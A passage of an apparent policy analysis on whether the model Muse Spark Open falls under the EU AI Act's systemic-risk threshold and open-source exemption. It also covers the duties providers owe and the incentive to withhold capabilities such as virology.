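For a model like Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters at a time, this gives a threshold of about 40 trillion tokens. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Removing virology might help a provider's case a little, but a model that still led in programming and reasoning would have difficulty qualifying.

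Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because its "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but apparently not all, use the model for free. If the model also poses systemic risk, Meta must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the licence allows. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

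Constantin concludes that the exemption gives no relief for frontier releases. It therefore gives developers little reason to split the models whose capabilities are most worth withholding. A smaller company with a less advanced model could save some paperwork by publishing a free core and selling a better version, but the exemption would be the same whether the company withheld dangerous virology capabilities or a tool for writing invoices.
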